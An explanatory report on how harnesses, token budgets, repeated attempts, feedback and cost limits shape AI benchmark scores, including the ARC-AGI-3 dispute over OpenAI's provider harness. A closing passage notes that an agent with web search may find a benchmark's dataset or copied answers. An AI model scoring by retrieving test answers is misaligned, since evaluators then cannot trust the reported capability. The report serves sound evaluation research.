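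This was a limited test. METR's adapted versions of the two products were still rough, and GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for use with Codex, might have done better in Codex than plain GPT-5 did. Time horizon estimates are also uncertain enough that the test could have missed a moderate improvement. But it does rule out a very large advantage for the commercial harnesses with these two models on these tasks.

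Opus 4.5 had gained 36 points on CORE-Bench when it ran in Claude Code instead of CORE-Agent. Both the tasks and the baseline harness were different in that comparison, so much of the gap may reflect how badly CORE-Agent suited Opus 4.5, rather than anything special about Claude Code. The size of a harness effect depends on both harnesses, and replacing a bad one can raise a score more than improving a good one.

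Liu and Han point out that most comparisons also run each setup only once, so readers can't separate the effect of the harness from ordinary variation between runs. They therefore ran seven models, including the recent Claude Opus 5.5, in three harnesses and repeated some runs with nothing changed. The harnesses were Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and little else.

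On 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically switched 13% of outcomes from pass to fail or the reverse. Rerunning the same harness also switched 13%, while changing the model switched 26%. No harness was best for every model. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses with the same model ruled out a difference of more than 5 points.

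They found a few larger effects. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. Testing only one of these models, or only one set of tasks, would have given a misleading picture of OpenCode.

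With 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. Liu and Han's bounds therefore depend mainly on the larger set, but that set contains only software repair tasks, and only four of the seven models ran on it. Their three harnesses are well-maintained products, so we can't learn much from the results about how far a poor harness can lower a score.

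*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found a similar pattern on longer tasks. It compares Claude Code, each developer's native harness and OpenCode on 36 AI research tasks, with three attempts at each. For any one model, the best-of-three score differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses. Average scores differed slightly more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi K2.7-Code. A harness may therefore make a model more reliable without much improving the best it can do, though the differences here are small.

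The choice of harness can greatly change the cost of a test even when it doesn't change the score. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness for GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable increase in tasks solved. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a more extreme difference for Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where one harness used 257 million input tokens and scored 52.1%, while another used 4 million and scored 57.8%.

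### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used HAL's public data to estimate how much harnesses matter overall. The data cover 18 models from leading developers on a range of agent benchmarks, usually with one harness built for the benchmark and one general-purpose harness. In a statistical model that already predicted scores from the benchmark and the cost of the run, adding the harness improved predictions more than adding which AI model was used. In some cases, changing the harness gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

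The effects also varied between AI models. On one benchmark, a specialized harness made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, switching to a specialized harness helped some models and hurt others.

For several reasons, these results don't establish that harnesses matter more than models in general. Most of the comparisons use HAL's general-purpose harness as the baseline, and Gundlach and colleagues say that a different baseline would have changed the results. A specialized harness may also fit its own benchmark too closely to be useful elsewhere. The 18 models were all fairly strong, which leaves less variation for the choice of model to explain. Controlling for cost probably further reduces the share of variation attributed to the model, since better models often cost more to run.

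In other comparisons, the choice of model matters more. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a study called Exgentic, in which the choice of closed model explained more of the variation than the agent's design did. Liu and Han report that on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model and 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness.

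*Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that on Claw-SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, the choice of harness changed scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. But Liu and Han note that one harness in the Claw-SWE-Bench study scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A badly connected harness can make harness design look far more important than it is.

Whether models or harnesses matter more probably depends on which ones a study includes. Adding a very weak model to any of these studies would increase the share of the variation in scores due to models, and adding a broken harness would increase the share due to harnesses.

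### How a harness helps

Comparing whole harnesses can't show which part made the difference. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness whose parts they could change one at a time. They tested it with three sizes of the open model Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and with Mistral-Medium-3.5.

**Context management** made the most difference when the context window was small. Without it, a run ended when its history outgrew the window. With a window of 32,000 tokens, this happened on 79% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and shortening or summarizing old material raised the success rate by an average of 36 points. With 128,000 tokens, it happened on 9% of tasks, and the gain was less than 3 points. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a similar benefit with a window of about 20,000 tokens. Shortening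 old tool results and stepping in when the agent repeated itself or stalled raised the number of fully solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169.

The harness's effect on **error recovery** is harder to isolate. On GAIA's Level 2, agents that hit a tool error still reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 57% with planner-actor-rater and 51% with planner-then-executor. A rater might catch an error that a simple loop would carry forward. But the planning harnesses also had different tools and did better overall, so their figures might have been higher anyway.

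The cause of OpenCode's trouble with Qwen3.8-27B is easier to trace. When the model's reply ran past the length limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue and OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended with a cut-off reply, and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, the number of passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. That fits the explanation, although a rise of this size could still be due to chance.

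**How much agents check their work** depends on how the harness encourages checking. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents use specialist scientific models to solve tasks in astronomy and genomics. Telling the agents to verify their answers hardly changed how much they checked, but giving them a dedicated verification tool changed it substantially. But more checking doesn't always produce better answers. When Fan and colleagues had the two strongest models keep a written plan on SWE-bench Verified, the models checked their work less after making edits. Costs fell by about 30%, and the success rate fell by 2 points or less.

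The same written plan helped the weakest model, Nemotron-3 30B, far more, raising its score by almost 12 points. With the plan, the share of its runs that ended before it had edited any file fell from 69% to 28%.

**Tool format** matters because models learn to use particular tools during training. Fan and colleagues removed the tools for reading, searching and editing files, leaving a command line that could do the same jobs. The 30B model's score fell from 25% to 10% on SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, two thirds of its runs ended after it tried to call tools that no longer existed. The 550B model's score rose from 66% to 69% on SWE-bench Verified at less than half the cost, apparently because it could combine several operations in one command. Mistral's model fell from 69% to 45% on SWE-bench Verified but rose from 37% to 44% on Terminal-Bench, where most of the work is already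 done in the command line.

Training can make a model dependent on one harness. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on examples from a single harness scored up to 29 points lower in another, while the original models' scores varied far less. This makes the HAL team's first explanation more plausible, although nobody outside Anthropic knows how closely the company tailors its models' training to Claude Code.

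A harness tends to add little when the task fits comfortably in the context window and the model can already plan, handle errors and use whatever tools it has. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, then its command line, and then replaced Claude Code with a version from a year earlier. Each time, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its normal result on the 45 hard tasks.

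## How much do larger budgets, repeated attempts and feedback change a score?

After choosing a harness, an evaluator still has to decide how many tokens each attempt may use, how many answers the model may submit, and whether to tell it when an answer is wrong. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of all three choices, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. The study measured it in tokens.

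### How the study worked

They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. Each model worked on five benchmarks in the same ReAct-style harness. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro test software skills. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many academic fields. In HealthBench, a language model grades medical advice against criteria that doctors wrote. The researchers used 12 tasks from FrontierMath and up to 100 from each of the other benchmarks.

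Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, more than published tests usually allow. When the history grew too long, the harness replaced the older parts with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers, and after each one a message prompted it to refine the answer or try something different. In one condition, the model received only confirmation that the harness had saved its answer. In the other, it received feedback on whether the answer was right, and the run ended at the first correct one. Each model had five runs per task in each condition.

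The study also includes two sets of hacking tests that AISI had run earlier, in which models were always told whether they had succeeded. In one, ten models attempted 71 short challenges with up to 50 million tokens per run. In the other, The Last Ones, five models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with up to 100 million tokens.

For each run *i*, the researchers recorded its final credit sᵢ (on most benchmarks, 1 if any of its answers was correct and 0 if none was) and the number of tokens κᵢ it had used when it first earned that credit. The run's score at a budget of *t* tokens is then

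Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

Averaging over all the runs gives a cumulative success curve, so a single experiment with a large budget can show what the score would have been at every smaller budget. The curve can't fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

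To decide whether a curve had flattened, they looked at the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

Here y(cap) is the score at the full budget and y(cap/2) is the score at half of it. The result, g, is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a score that rises from 60% to 60.6% over the last doubling gives a g of about 2. The researchers treated a curve as flat if g was below 1, that is, if the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

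This threshold is very low for the amount of data. A curve for 100 tasks with five runs each contains 500 runs, so two late successes are enough for it to count as rising. A FrontierMath curve contains only 60 runs, so one late success is enough. Borderline curves could easily have been classified differently.

### Gains beyond the usual budget

The table shows the average gain when the researchers raised the budget from the largest that published tests typically use to their own. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

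| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Larger budgets raised scores substantially on the first two benchmarks and hardly at all on the others, but these gains are hard to compare because the budgets grew by such different amounts. The budget for Humanity's Last Exam grew 78-fold, while the one for Terminal-Bench grew by only about a third. Terminal-Bench scores were rising nearly as fast as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving when they reached the cap. HealthBench is the clearest case of a larger budget making little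 difference, since 625 times as many tokens added almost nothing.

Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro limit time or the number of steps rather than tokens, so their usual token budgets are estimates, and they are the top of a wide range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports a much larger gain, about 25%, on the two software benchmarks because it starts from 1 million tokens.

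The averages for Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath also don't show the large differences between models, which have a spread of 10 to 11 points on each test. The FrontierMath result is especially uncertain because each of the twelve problems is worth 8 points, and newer models may have seen the public problems in training.

All ten models were still improving on the short hacking challenges at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the testing firm Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so each new gain took twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

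### Why newer models can lose more from a tight budget

Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. A fixed token budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, which lowers the scores of newer models that could have finished those tasks but not of older models that would have failed them anyway.

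Larger token budgets greatly increase models' time horizons. AISI estimates a model's time horizon for hacking as the length of task it completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, this is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so evaluators who keep using the smaller one will underestimate how fast models are improving.

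The longer study divides the improvement between model generations into reach (how many tasks a model solves in at least two runs), reliability (how often it solves them) and efficiency (how few tokens it needs). Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, were more reliable on all but HealthBench, and used fewer tokens on only four.

Newer models don't always gain more from each additional token, though. The gain from a tenfold increase in tokens rose clearly with release date on the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but barely on the other three benchmarks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly reports no consistent trend in the gain per token, although the largest useful budget has grown over time. The main change seems to be that newer models keep making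 progress for longer.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that much of this effect arises because larger tasks take more work, as they do for people. On this view, a model is using extra computing power to get better performance only when its cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same task. A tight budget on a week-long task is then more like giving a person an afternoon to do it than like withholding extra help.

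*MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI built with METR, tests whether models can recreate an existing program without seeing its code. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 recreated a 16,000-line bioinformatics program in 14 hours for $251, and its best versions failed one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. Many software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10, which would have stopped the model after at most 4% of the $251. The original code is public, however, so it may have been in the model's training data.

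### Repeated answers and feedback

Allowing more than one answer raised scores on all five main benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate rose by 25 points between the first answer and the end of the run when the model got feedback on whether it was right, and by 9 points without feedback. On SWE-bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback had no statistically clear effect on the other three benchmarks.

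Feedback gives the model information that the question does not contain. The researchers left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam because a model could have worked through the options, but even on an open question, each rejection rules out an answer. An estimate of the most a model can do should include this help if the model's users would have it too. A programmer can run tests on a piece of code, and a hacker can see whether a break-in worked. But feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where real users are least likely to have it because people usually ask expert questions when they don't know the answer.

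Even the 9-point gain involves some outside help, because the grader gave a run credit if any of its answers was correct. The model was not told which answer was right, and a user would have had to choose among them.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task in each independent attempt. Ten attempts all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so at least one succeeds about 89% of the time. A user who can recognize a right answer therefore gets one about 89% of the time. On average only two of the ten answers are right, so a user who picks one at random is right 20% of the time, no better than with a single attempt. Some users may fall between these two. In a small pilot by the AISI researchers, a language model choosing among a model's answers recovered much of the difference between random choice and perfect recognition on some benchmarks.

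The 89% also assumes that the model has a 20% chance on this particular task. If it scores 20% on a whole benchmark because it always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never the rest, ten attempts will still give 20%. Results on Humanity's Last Exam lie between these extremes. Splitting the 5 million tokens across ten separate runs raised the average score from 42% to 61%. A 20% chance on every question in each short run would have given 89%, so the models must have had almost no chance on many questions.

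Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If it accepts 2% of wrong answers, a model that submits ten has an 18% chance of passing. The researchers checked for this on Humanity's Last Exam and found that the grader had accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, far too few to explain the gain.

Grading on HealthBench was much noisier. The researchers checked a sample and found scores too high by more than 0.2 (out of 1) about 17% of the time, and too low by that much about 18% of the time. These errors would cancel out in an average, but a rule that needs only one good result in ten favors runs that were scored too high. Some of HealthBench's rise from 50% to 78% with ten runs may therefore be noise, although the researchers argue that the errors cancel out.

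*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k, which needs only one success in k attempts, describes repeated attempts by the current model and does not set an upper limit on what that model could do after more training. A model could therefore exceed its pass@10 score if the evaluator permits fine-tuning.

### What a flat curve means

A model can sometimes score higher than the level at which its curve flattens. On Humanity's Last Exam, nine of the twelve curves (six models, with and without feedback) had flattened by 5 million tokens. But the 19-point gain from ten separate runs used the same total number of tokens as one long run, so the models could answer more questions than they did in the long run.

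The stopping rule also affected the curves. To save tokens, the harness ended a run when a judge decided that the model had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row. Without feedback, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended this way, so a larger budget couldn't have improved them. The other 2% used up their tokens. The models might have kept repeating themselves if the runs had continued, but we can't tell from the curves.

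In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) measured when starting again becomes better than continuing. They gave four agents 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes and speeding up code, with sessions of up to 100 million tokens. They compared solutions using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

Their baseline was an agent that makes separate attempts and keeps the best one. Compare the best of ten attempts with one further attempt. Any of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the group of ten wins ten times in eleven, which is odds of 10 to 1, or 400 Elo points. In general, the best of n attempts leads the best of m attempts by

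400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Making ten times as many attempts, which uses ten times as many tokens, always adds 400 points to the score. Several agents at first improved faster than this by building on their own work, but all of them eventually fell behind this rate.

On one packing problem, the model Kimi K2.7 fell behind the baseline after 38 million tokens. With a total budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points (winning about 82% of comparisons) and ten short sessions by 355. An evaluator who had tried only the long session or only the ten short ones would have underestimated what the model could do with the same budget. The detailed comparison covers one model on one problem, although an intermediate split also did best on a second benchmark.

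Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits to an approach early and spends the rest of the session refining it. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports something similar in agents that train other models. On harder tasks, additional tokens improved how the agents carried out their strategy but didn't lead them to a better one. In one programming contest, the agents' progress leveled off even though better results were possible. The ten best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them.

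A larger budget can lower a score. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that a higher reasoning-effort setting reduced accuracy in most of their runs. Evaluators who allow a large budget should therefore test smaller ones too.

AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking when additional tokens stop helping a model solve new tasks. Evaluators could reasonably stop adding tokens at that point, though a new harness or a different way of dividing the tokens could still raise the score.

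### Setting a limit on cost

An evaluator can measure how well a model does for a given amount of money, instead of looking for a budget beyond which nothing improves. Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost and mark the frontier, the systems for which no alternative is both cheaper and at least as accurate. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

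More often, the better system costs more. On *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of 75 healthcare tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 38 for $136 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 43 for $354. Sonnet's successes cost about $3.60 each, while Opus's five additional successes cost another $218, or about $44 each.

Cost limits also make comparisons fairer. *DeltaSelect* (2026) reports that an earlier paper, *AI Agents That Matter*, showed that repeated sampling can distort comparisons between agent designs and argued for controlling cost. Without such control, a simple agent that makes ten attempts can appear better designed than a more sophisticated one that makes only one.

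Irregular proposes choosing the budget limit by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If a run costs $10 and succeeds 20% of the time, each success costs $50 on average. Cost per success is high when the budget is very small, because few runs finish, and rises again when the budget is very large, because more money is spent on runs that can no longer succeed. An evaluator can find the budget between these extremes that gives the lowest cost per success.

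That budget suits a company that plans to use the model for many similar tasks. It is less suitable for estimating what an attacker could do, because someone who expects to make thousands of dollars from one break-in has good reason to keep spending after the cost per success starts to rise. Another approach, suggested by Redwood Research's comparison with human cost, is to set a higher limit for tasks that would take a person longer. A flat $10 limit might be generous for a task that takes a person ten minutes, but it is tiny for one that takes a week.

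A cost limit defines a model's ceiling more clearly but doesn't make it easier to find. When token prices fall, the same money buys more tokens, so the ceiling at a fixed cost can rise even though the model hasn't changed. A fixed token budget avoids this, but the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts with different models.

For most purposes, a limit based on what users would plausibly spend is more informative than a low default or an unlimited budget. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown similarly calls for safety frameworks to account for realistic use of large amounts of computing power in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference. In hacking tests, realistic use already includes very large token budgets. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, which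 almost any attacker could afford.

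## When does the harness do the work the test was meant to measure?

A larger budget lets a model do more work, whereas a harness can do part of the task itself. If the harness contained a file of answers, the score would show only that somebody had solved the tasks beforehand. Real cases are harder to judge. The best-documented case is a dispute that ran through most of 2026 over a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3.

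### A test meant to rule out preparation

In March 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of 135 games. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and either presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trying things. The foundation publishes 25 games, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, and keeps the other 55 for a prize competition.

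The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and a model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Any setup that makes a model waste moves is therefore very costly. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the model can reason for as long as its budget allows without a penalty.

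The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives a best launch score of 0.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 did worse. Every model got the same short prompt and no tools. ARC Prize described this as testing without a harness, but there was a small one. A program had to send each new grid to the model and decide how much of the past to include, and that decision mattered a great deal.

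ARC Prize kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure how well a model copes with something new, and a harness can bring in the intelligence of the engineers who wrote it. Someone who has played the public games can write the solutions into the software. The foundation proved this by releasing a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves. Even someone who hasn't seen a particular game can write in strategies that suit games of this kind. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports Chollet's argument that ordinary people solve the games without instructions or tools, so a system with general intelligence shouldn't need special help either. Custom harnesses went on a separate community leaderboard, where entrants report their own scores.

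The foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tried the harnesses on the whole public set. A harness from Duke University lets the model write Python code to search the record of its own moves. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that success on games the designers had seen does not carry over to games they hadn't. The Decoder likewise described the 97.1% as a result on a known game.

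But TR87 isn't among the three games that *ARC-AGI-3* names as targets. If the researchers built the harness only for those three, it did carry over to TR87, and the experiment shows patchy transfer rather than none.

### What the model could remember

By late July, Claude Opus 5 had the top official score on ARC-AGI-3, 30.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had only 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished long video games. ARC Prize had earlier reviewed 160 replays of two older models in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and OpenAI now did something similar. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to what the official harness kept between moves.

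GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each reply. The harness discarded this reasoning and kept only the reply, which contained the chosen action and sometimes a brief note. On every turn the model could see its past actions but not the plans behind them, so it had to figure out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells and takes at least one character per cell, so the history could hold at most 42 grids. One level of vc33 takes about 50 actions, so even if the model played it as efficiently as a person, its first moves would be gone from the history before the level ended.

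OpenAI reran the games through its own interface with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the history, and compaction replaces a history that grows too long with a summary instead of cutting off the oldest part. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. With its reasoning retained, the model spent less time thinking before each move and stuck to more coherent strategies.

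The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the official 7.8% and with Opus 5's 30.2%. Neither comparison is valid, because OpenAI's two figures come from the 25 public games and the official scores come from the semi-private ones. The settings roughly tripled the score, as OpenAI claimed, rather than multiplying it by five. The scores also don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is ahead of Opus 5, because the two models played different games in different harnesses. It is unclear whether to adjust the scores up or down for the difference in games, because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public set as easier than the private one, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes it as harder than the semi-private set.

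OpenAI argues more broadly that every score partly reflects the test setup. It trained GPT-5.6 Sol to work with access to its earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex run it that way, so a test that deletes the reasoning measures the model under conditions those products never use. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument, and it recommends its own settings to anyone comparing models. Still, the mechanism it describes is plausible, and ARC Prize's later tests support it.

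ARC Prize replied that a standardized approach, without developer-specific settings, keeps comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, the disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had used an older type of OpenAI interface that lacked features the Claude interface already had. If so, the official setup did not actually treat the two companies' models equally.

### Two scores for the same model

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward whatever notes it writes. Its Provider Adapter harness uses context features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, this harness compacts long histories and preserves private reasoning between requests in a form outsiders can't read.

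The Standard harness has changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced, along with results for an earlier Claude model, a new version of the prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry context forward. Scores from March and from later months therefore come from slightly different tests.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a September 2026 test on the semi-private games in both harnesses. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 in the Standard harness and 98.6% for $17,332 in the adapter. The best adapter score, 99.9%, came from a slightly lower reasoning setting and cost $18,817. ARC Prize runs each configuration once, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% may be chance, but the gap between the harnesses is far too large for chance to explain.

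Raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, but in the adapter the score stayed between 98.4% and 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning set to "none". This is odd if retained reasoning was the adapter's main benefit, since the model should have had little reasoning to retain. Compaction may have mattered more than OpenAI's July account suggests, or the model may have put its thinking into its ordinary replies. Testing each feature separately would help to show which explanation is right.

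OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% score, and many news reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which admits it made the same comparison, points out that the closest match is GPT-6's 62.7% against GPT-5.6's 7.8%, both from ARC Prize's own harness. That is still a large improvement. Readers of ARC Prize's *Results* could easily repeat the mistake, because the table gives one score per model and lists GPT-5.6's 7.78% in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95%.

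By November the table also listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It doesn't list the harness used for each score, so readers can't tell from it whether the three models would rank in the same order in the Standard harness.

The Standard score still shows how well a model plays when it has to decide for itself what to write down. That is a useful skill, and GPT-6 Astra's own notes evidently helped it much less than OpenAI's software did. But the boundary between model and harness also depends on where the software runs. From the start, ARC Prize accepted whatever a developer did on its own servers, including using tools, because outsiders can't see it. If OpenAI had built retained reasoning and compaction into every request, the whole gain would have counted as the model's own under the original rules. ARC Prize expects good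 harness ideas to move from the harness into the model, and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting models and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

### Three questions about an aid

In his response to OpenAI's July results, Chollet rules out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general-purpose settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every customer of the interface. He concedes that using different settings for different developers could make comparisons unequal, but considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

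His line combines three considerations that can conflict: whether the aid transfers to unseen tasks, whether it contains knowledge of the task, and whether ordinary users have it.

**Transfer** is the easiest to test. Engineers build a harness on one set of games and evaluators score it on another, like a development set and a test set. The program that replays human moves would fail at once on a new game. Retained reasoning and compaction transfer very well, since OpenAI uses them in ordinary products and GPT-6 Astra got its near-perfect score on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

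Python tools like Duke's fall somewhere in between. The first milestone prize in the 2026 competition went to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python, a setup ARC Prize likens to the Duke harness. Entrants can't see the competition's games, so the method must transfer at least well enough to beat the other entries. The 0% on BP35 therefore seems weaker evidence that such tools help only on familiar games.

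**Knowledge of the task** is harder to establish, because people disagree about what counts. On the day ARC-AGI-3 launched, Symbolica published a harness in which one copy of the model directs several others and receives short summaries of what they find. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a Hacker News discussion, lairv noted that Symbolica said the harness wasn't specific to ARC. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. Both could be partly right, because splitting work among copies of a model is a general method, but a prompt written for these games can add advice about how to play them. An evaluator could separate the effects of the method and the advice by keeping the harness's structure and replacing its prompt with a neutral one.

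Knowledge of a test doesn't guarantee a good score. One entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* uses nine skills that its makers extracted from competition logs. It scored 12.3% on the public games for $5,300. Another entry keeps a file of facts the agent has confirmed and scored 43.9% for $1,406. The entries may differ in other ways, so this is not a clean comparison of the two aids.

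Chollet's line also doesn't exclude knowledge that enters through training. A developer could generate millions of similar games and train a model on them, and the model would then need no special harness. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not anyone intended it. Those benchmarks use numbers to represent colors. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the correct colors in its reasoning even though the prompt neither named the benchmark nor explained the color code. A minimal harness would not have prevented that. Private games that differ from anything public are a better defense, though a developer could still train on games of the same general type.

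Press accounts of GPT-6 Astra conflict on whether its adapter is available to ordinary users. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. TNW's description fits OpenAI's July post, which recommends the same two settings to its customers. Rivals can't run their own models through OpenAI's service, but they can build equivalent features.

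Open-source harnesses are available to everyone, including users of other companies' models. Strands Agents reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level and scored 99.95% with its general-purpose harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. TNW reports that Opus 5 also completed every level with a harness from Nvidia. Outside teams can normally test only on the public games, so these results probably don't cover the same tasks as the official score. The harnesses meet the availability requirement, but they would need to be tested on private games to show how well they transfer.

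Retained reasoning and compaction pass on all three counts. They keep the model from losing work it has already done, without explaining the rules of any game or suggesting a move. It is therefore reasonable to treat the 99.9% score as something GPT-6 Astra can do, and TNW's headline overstates the harness's contribution. The score was still achieved with a particular setup, and OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators recommends labeling comparisons between separately optimized setups as comparisons of systems.

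### When web search finds the answers

Web search is a harder case for Chollet's line because it is a general tool that can still reveal a test's contents. Nobody developed it for a particular benchmark, and ordinary users have it. Epoch AI warns that an agent may find the benchmark's original dataset, or a site that has copied parts of it. It adds that evaluators need to keep updating a list of blocked sites because the web is so large.

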